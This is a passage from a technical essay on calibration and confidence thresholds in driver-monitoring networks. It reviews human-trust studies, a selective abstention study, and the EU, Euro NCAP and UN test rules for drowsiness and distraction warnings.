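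These ratios hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. In simulated fog with 30 metres of visibility, fusion with the clear-weather ratios dropped to 0.43, while a small network that adjusts the ratios according to the image reached 0.50. So part of the loss came from using clear-weather ratios in fog, but much of it came from the sensors detecting less. The small network had trained on the same three levels of simulated fog, so 0.50 is an optimistic figure for real weather.

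### When people read the score

*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes automated vehicle designs that show the system's confidence to the driver as a percentage, bar graph, gauge or simulated heart rate. Drivers trust the system less when it shows low confidence, and the extra information can add to their workload.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI system's stated confidence is wrong. Their 126 participants identified American cities from photographs with advice from an AI system. The advice was right 70% of the time in every group, but the average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. People in the overconfident (80%) group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the calibrated (70%) group. The advice improved their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9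 in the calibrated group. Only 26% of the overconfident group noticed that the system was overconfident.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the overconfidence and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. Most now recognised it, and participants followed wrong advice less often (32%). But they also rejected more good advice, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

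With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for overconfident scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge from the stated confidence alone whether an AI system's answer was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 trials. Participants with an overconfident system at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers but only 19% in the last ten trials, in effect tuning their own threshold. The conditions favored learning, because the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time, and because drivers rarely get 50 prompt, unambiguous corrections. When high confidence indicated a wrong answer, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

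People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 people videos in which an automated car might need the driver to take over. The participants' stated trust quickly adjusted to the system's accuracy, which was 95%, 80% or 70%, but their behaviour still depended on whether they had started with too much trust or too little.

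In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked people to make decisions from forecasts of rain and loan repayment. Calibrating the forecasts did not by itself bring people's decisions into line with them, but a further correction for how people perceive probabilities helped. Under their formula, people perceive 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%, so the correction makes the displayed numbers more extreme. Their original network had an ECE of only 9% for rain and 6% for loans, which left little for calibration to improve. I3D's calibration error on driver clips was considerably larger.

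Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found that people did better on four tasks when an AI system appeared more confident than it was. But they chose how much to exaggerate using a model of how people use advice, fitted to thousands of earlier decisions. Their result is a reason to design the display around its readers, but it does not make an untested network's accidental overconfidence useful. A score exaggerated for display should also not go to the part of the car that makes automatic decisions.

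### A driver monitor that can abstain

*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on thresholds in driver monitoring. Its network uses cabin video, heart rate and skin conductance to classify the demand on the driver as low or high, rather than to recognize actions. High demand is the dangerous state, and a miss is a high-demand clip that the system accepts as low.

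They compared accepting every prediction with three ways of abstaining, all set to the same coverage:

| Policy | Coverage | High-demand clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 17.37% |
| Abstain at random | 84.39% | 14.67% |
| Abstain below a confidence threshold | 84.39% | 10.27% |
| Learned gate | 84.39% | 5.28% |

Thresholds on entropy or on the gap between the top two logits also gave 10.27%. With only two classes, these measures always rank clips in the same order as confidence, so they cannot do better.

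The learned gate is a second model that estimates whether the first one is right, much like the check that Rabanser and Papernot propose. Its inputs include confidence, the quality of the body signals, and whether a video-only network gives a different answer. Training gives extra weight to serious mistakes. Qiu and colleagues choose the gate's threshold on separate calibration data by maximising a total that rewards right answers and penalises misses, other errors, abstentions and delay. Part of the gate's advantage over plain confidence may come from accounting for how serious different mistakes are, since a single confidence threshold treats "low" and "high" answers alike.

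The gate did not increase the number of correct answers. Over four training runs, it missed or abstained on 17.99% of high-demand clips, slightly more than the original miss rate of 17.37%. The next table shows this for the run at 84.39% coverage, with the gate's counts calculated from its published rates.

| Clips | Accept everything | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| High demand, recognised | 3,130 | 3,111 |
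| High demand, missed | 658 | 200 |
| High demand, abstained | 0 | 477 |
| Low demand, recognised | 463 | 276 |
| Low demand, labelled high | 3 | 3 |
| Low demand, abstained | 0 | 187 |

The gate turned 458 misses and 19 correctly labelled clips into interventions. An intervention may be what a driver under high demand needs, but the system also intervened on 187 of the 466 low-demand clips (40%). In a real car, drivers might start to ignore a monitor that interrupts them that often.

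The table also shows why the penalties for errors and interventions should be set before choosing the gate. The network was wrong on 658 of the 1,121 clips it labelled "low", or 59%. If a miss carries a penalty of 9 and an intervention or a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, the total is about 5,900 for accepting every answer, 2,500 for using the gate, and 1,100 for intervening on every "low" answer. Qiu and colleagues used their own penalties, so this doesn't show that their threshold was wrong, but it does show how much the best policy depends on the penalties chosen.

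How often a "low" answer is wrong depends on the mix of clips as well as the network's error rates. In this test, 89% of the clips showed high demand. If only 10% did and the network made errors at the same rates, a "low" answer would be wrong about 2% of the time, so intervening on every "low" answer would make no sense.

A second gate in the same paper missed 7.2% of high-demand clips and abstained on 3.8%. It labelled 3,370 high-demand clips correctly, more than the original network did. Abstaining cannot add correct labels, so this gate must have replaced some of the network's labels, probably with those of a slower vision-language model. But it also labelled 131 low-demand clips as high-demand, instead of three.

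One weakness of the task is that the demand labels follow from the driving scenario. A simple model given only the scenario reached a balanced accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 91.0% for the network. Adding the network's scores to that model raised its balanced accuracy to 92.4%, so the scores contained some information beyond the scenario, but not much.

### Thresholds that drift

A threshold corresponds to the same risk of error only while the relation between score and outcome stays the same. In the driver-monitoring study, that relation varied even between training runs on the same data. The gate's coverage ranged from 79% to 90%, and its misses from 4.2% to 6.5%.

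The differences between people and scenarios were more serious. Qiu and colleagues describe the network as reasonably calibrated overall but much less reliable for some combinations of driver and scenario. It was least reliable for one participant in an anger scenario, another in a sadness scenario and a third in a fear scenario. Thresholds chosen on validation data to keep the risk at a fixed level did not do so for the test groups.

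Setting a separate threshold for each scenario made the problem worse. For the second gate, misses rose from 7.2% to 7.6%, and misses plus abstentions rose from 11.0% to 12.1%. One likely reason is that each threshold was then based on fewer clips. Separate thresholds also would not help with a scenario that nobody had anticipated.

The clearest failure came in an artificial test of early warning, in which driver demand switched from low to high. With the default threshold, the forecasting models warned almost all the time. Qiu and colleagues then chose thresholds that limited false alarms on validation data. With these thresholds, the best model caught every switch in the test, but its false-alarm rate was 76%.

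A missing sensor can also shift the balance. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the heart-rate and skin signals with zeros in a stronger version of the network, its miss rate fell from 15.2% to 8.4%. A threshold tuned with working sensors would therefore no longer produce the same error rates after one of them failed, even though the lower miss rate looks like an improvement.

Abstaining does not by itself protect against such changes, because the decision to abstain relies on the same scores. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with distorted photographs and with tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The stronger the change, the further accuracy on accepted images fell below what it would have been if the scores had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one. A carmaker therefore needs a separate way to detect unfamiliar conditions, and has to keep checking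 accepted predictions against real outcomes for individual drivers and situations.

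## Where are such scores used, and what do safety rules test?

Researchers propose using action recognition to warn distracted drivers, time hand-overs, adjust comfort settings, read gestures and predict manoeuvres. The main European safety tests for driver monitoring rely on simpler measurements, such as where the driver looks, how long the eyes stay closed and how the car moves in its lane. The EU's rules on drowsiness and distraction warnings and Euro NCAP's 2026 star-rating tests for cars check whether a warning arrives and how quickly, but they don't require a confidence score.

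### Four uses inside the car

Roitberg and colleagues group the uses by SAE level, which runs from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Up to level 3, a person either drives or must be ready to take over, so the main use is detecting distraction. The score determines whether the car warns the driver, or how much notice it gives before handing back control. Roitberg and colleagues cite Deo and Trivedi's finding that using the infotainment system makes drivers seem less ready to take over. If the network gives "sitting still" a score of 0.97 while the driver is scrolling through a menu, the car gives no warning or hands back control too soon.

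At levels 4 and 5 the car no longer needs a driver, and the network would instead help keep passengers comfortable. For example, the car could drive more smoothly while someone drinks tea or sleeps. Most confident errors here would do little harm, such as causing a spilled drink. A more serious error might be confidently labeling a passenger who has lost consciousness as sleeping, because the car would then keep driving smoothly instead of seeking help.

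Gesture control replaces buttons on a car's central console with hand signals. The car carries out a command if its softmax score is high enough, so a confident error triggers a command that nobody gave. This hardly matters for the radio volume, which the driver can turn down again. But most hand movements in a car are not commands, so the recogniser constantly processes unknown actions, which often get high softmax scores.

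The fourth use is predicting a dangerous manoeuvre during manual driving, such as a turn into traffic, early enough to warn the driver or take control. False alarms are more serious here than in the other three uses because the car may brake or steer against a driver who is doing nothing wrong. A high score is also harder to justify, because the network must make its prediction from incomplete evidence, before the manoeuvre happens.

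In their introduction, Roitberg and colleagues warn that a wrong decision made with high confidence can have tragic outcomes, but they do not describe an accident that happened this way.

### What fitted systems measure

Carmakers first inferred the driver's state from steering and lane position and added cameras more recently, according to the *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* by TRL, a British transport research company. The cameras mostly track the eyes and head. Euro NCAP requires continuous eye and head tracking for the highest ratings, according to its announcement of the 2026 tests.

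Suppliers have built products around these measurements. Optalert's *Direct Mapping to the KSS* describes a drowsiness score from 0 to 10, which the company calculates every minute from blinks and eyelid closure. A score of 8 is a level of drowsiness, not an 80% chance that the driver is drowsy, so it cannot be checked for calibration as a softmax score can.

It is hard for outsiders to establish how many cars also use an action classifier. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which covers drowsiness warnings, requires a manufacturer to list every input its system uses, but only the approval authority or its test laboratory may see the list. The laboratory may not share the secondary inputs even with the authority. The same confidentiality applies to distraction warnings. A production car could therefore use an action classifier as a secondary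 input without any public document showing it.

Bhalla and colleagues, who include researchers at the supplier Aumovio, wrote in 2025 that differences in camera position, sensor type and surroundings still hold back activity recognition in real cars. A carmaker may have to solve the problem separately for each car model.

### Drowsiness: a pass mark of 40%

The drowsiness regulation has applied since 6 July 2022 to passenger and goods vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h. Like the later regulation on distraction, it fills in the details of the EU's General Safety Regulation, 2019/2144. The system must analyse the vehicle's behaviour, for instance by detecting that the driver is making fewer small steering corrections and more large ones, and wandering more within the lane. Physiological measurements may support this analysis, but the system must be able to work without biometric information such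 as facial recognition.

The car must warn a driver who reaches level 8 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, described as "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". Manufacturers test this on at least ten people, who usually rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. The main measure is sensitivity:

sensitivity = warned episodes / (warned episodes + missed episodes)

The manufacturer calculates sensitivity for each participant and averages the results. The average must exceed 40%, or reach 35% if the test takes place on an open road. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show that the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. The Commission says these thresholds are modest because the technology is immature and measures drowsiness indirectly.

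The counting rules make even 40% easier to reach than it sounds. A warning counts as a success if the participant's previous or next rating is 7 or more, but not warning counts as a miss only once the participant has reached level 8. If a participant stays at level 7 for an hour, a warning is therefore recorded as a success, while nothing is recorded if the system doesn't warn.

Ten people are also too few to tell a poor system from an acceptable one. If each participant has one drowsy episode, the system must catch at least five of the ten to exceed 40%. A system that catches only 30% of episodes in the long run would still pass about 15% of the time, and one that catches half would fail about 38% of the time.

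The regulation sets no numerical limit on false alarms. It requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid or minimise errors, but the pass mark depends only on sensitivity. A system that warned every driver continuously would therefore pass with 100% sensitivity, although no carmaker would sell it and the general duty to minimise errors would count against it.

The test laboratory also runs at least one test of its own, following a protocol the manufacturer supplies. The system passes as soon as it gives a warning. If it gives none, the laboratory may repeat the test up to twice.

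### Distraction: a timer on the driver's gaze

The distraction rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) apply from 7 July 2024. The regulation's *Annexes* (2023) define distraction almost entirely by gaze. The car must warn drivers who look too long at an area that starts 30 degrees below eye level and excludes the windscreen and its surroundings. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more and 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. The limit can be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared.

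Some of the activities in Drive&Act trigger a warning under this rule without the system recognising them. A driver with a magazine in their lap gets a warning because they are looking down. But a driver who eats a sandwich or holds a phone to their ear while watching the road gets no warning, and neither does one who stares out of the side window. An action recogniser would help most when the driver is looking somewhere the rule accepts but their hands or mind are busy.

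In the test, a driver looks in turn at up to 14 places, including both knees, the lap, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. The driver does this once between 20 and 35 km/h and once between 50 and 65 km/h. A warning has to come within 6.5 seconds at the lower speeds and 4 seconds at the higher ones, including half a second for measurement error. One test driver is enough, by default someone with no glasses, hat, mask or beard.

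A place that produces no warning is re-tested up to twice, each time with a different distracting action, and the system fails only if it misses all three times. A system that randomly missed 20% of gazes would miss three in a row 0.8% of the time, so it would pass all 28 measurements (14 places at two speeds) about 80% of the time. But real misses are seldom random. If the steering wheel hides the driver's eyes whenever they look at one knee, the system will probably miss that place all three times and fail.

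Manufacturers must also submit results from repeated tests with drivers who represent the population, and describe the conditions that degrade the system. As with drowsiness, they must minimise false alarms, but the rules set no numerical limit.

The annexes allow manufacturers to add warnings based on other information about the driver's behaviour, which leaves room for action recognition. An overconfident recogniser used only for these extra warnings could miss one or give a needless one, but the car would still have to give the mandatory gaze warning. This limits the harm from inflated scores as long as the person is driving.

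These rules are also spreading beyond the EU. In March 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum received a proposal based on the distraction regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The forum adopted it as UN Regulation 183, together with Regulation 182 on drowsiness. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as the expected date of entry into force.

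### Euro NCAP's wider test

Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but good ratings help sell cars. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), in use since January 2026, gives driver monitoring 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement. The protocol covers more kinds of distraction than the EU rules, including looks at a passenger or out of a side window and short glances that add up. It also rewards systems that detect impairment from alcohol or drugs.

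Manufacturers submit a dossier with their own test results. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests the following values, which it calls indicative and not pass criteria:

| Driver state | Definition in the protocol | Detection rate | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road of 3 to 4 seconds | 80%, or 60% for eye movements to mirrors and instruments | 0.05 |
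| Short distraction | 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds | 60% | 0.05 |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone | 60% | 0.05 |
| Drowsiness | Sleepiness above level 7 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 40% | 0.01 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 40% | 0.005 |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 seconds, or no look at the road within 3 seconds of a warning | 60% | 0.001 |

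Even phone use, the entry most like an action class, is defined by gaze. In the basic version, the driver looks at a phone on the knee, in the lap or in a holder, and a system could detect many of these looks without recognising the phone. The advanced version, worth 2.5 points, includes a phone held up in view of the windscreen. Looking at it can be almost the same as looking at the road, so recognising the phone or the raised hand would probably help.

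A network trained on driver activities would classify eating and smoking, but the protocol lists them, along with laughing, singing and sneezing, as possible disturbances to the monitoring. Manufacturers must describe how these behaviours affect their system. Talking is the only behaviour during which the system must keep working.

The guidance improves on the EU rules by suggesting false-alert rates, but it suggests too little driving to verify the lowest of them. It proposes 30 to 100 hours by day and the same by night. If a system gives no false sleep alerts in the maximum 200 hours, its true rate could still be as high as 0.015 per hour (the upper 95% limit), three times the suggested value. Verifying the suggested rate of 0.001 per hour for unresponsive drivers would take about 3,000 hours without a false alert.

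That last figure matters because the car can slow down and stop itself after a distinct warning. At 0.001 false alerts per hour, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would produce 1,000 false alerts daily. An attentive driver can cancel the manoeuvre by responding, so few of these alerts should end with a stopped car, but each would still alarm someone.

### Detection rates are not confidence

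Unlike a detection rate, a calibrated confidence depends on how often the danger occurs. Suppose drivers look away for too long once an hour. At the suggested values, a system would give 0.8 correct alerts and 0.05 false ones per hour, so 94% of its alerts would be right. If drivers fall asleep once in 1,000 hours, the system would give 0.4 correct sleep alerts and 5 false ones per 1,000 hours, so 7% of its sleep alerts would be right.

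Both systems would match the guidance. Even a 7% chance of sleep may well justify a loud warning. But if the second system attached a confidence of 0.95 to its sleep alerts, that number would be far too high, and the dossier would not reveal the error, because the template covers the sensors, operating principle, trigger conditions, detection rates and false alerts, but not the scores behind them.

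This omission is defensible for a simple warning, since a threshold tuned on real outcomes can work well even if the scores are inflated. But Euro NCAP also rewards cars that use the driver's state for other decisions. When the driver looks away, the car should brake or warn of a collision at least 0.2 seconds earlier than usual, which is about 4 metres at 80 km/h. The car has to switch to this earlier timing within one second of the driver looking away, whereas the warning for a long distraction comes after three or four seconds. Both responses depend on how long the driver has looked away, so the protocol does not require the car to use a probability.

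Manufacturers could measure calibration with little extra work, because they already review recordings of natural driving to decide which alerts were false. They could store the score for every short stretch of those recordings, including those without alerts, label a random sample, and draw a reliability diagram. The scripted recordings used to measure detection rates would be unsuitable because their mix of behaviours is staged.

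### Knowing when the camera cannot see

One part of Euro NCAP's test resembles abstention. If dark sunglasses, a cap, a long fringe or a hand at the top of the steering wheel stops the system from working, the car has to tell the driver within ten seconds. The EU rules also require a failure warning when something permanently covers the sensor. These requirements address things that block the camera's view. A driver who is in full view of a clean camera but doing something the network never learned would not trigger either warning, although the network's output would be just as unreliable.

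The laboratories check these claims in person. According to Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), they choose at least half of the relevant gaze locations at random, and the test driver wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, mask or pair of dark sunglasses. A warning for a long distraction may be off by at most 0.2 seconds. The test driver also drives the car on public roads and notes every irrelevant warning, such as a distraction alert given while the driver is watching the road. If irrelevant warnings are a serious problem, Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw the points. This drive could expose a system that is often wrong, whatever its confidence score, but a rare confident error would probably not occur during it.

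### When the car is driving

Separate UN regulations cover cars that help the driver and cars that replace the driver for part of a journey. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that steer and control speed together. According to its text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, such systems never replace the driver, who stays responsible throughout. An April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would strengthen monitoring of drivers who disengage and add manoeuvres the system starts by itself.

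Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, describes the activated system as "in primary control". The driver may do other things but has to take over again when the system reaches its limits. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

The driver's activity matters most in this situation, yet the EU's gaze test may no longer apply. The distraction annexes allow the warning to switch off while another system does all the driving, provided that system has appropriate driver monitoring of its own. If a carmaker used an action score to decide how much notice to give, then with the warning off, the 3.5-second gaze limit would not protect against a confident mistake. A useful test would request a hand-over while drivers perform activities the network was trained to recognise and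 some it was not, then compare the notice the car gives with the time each driver needs.
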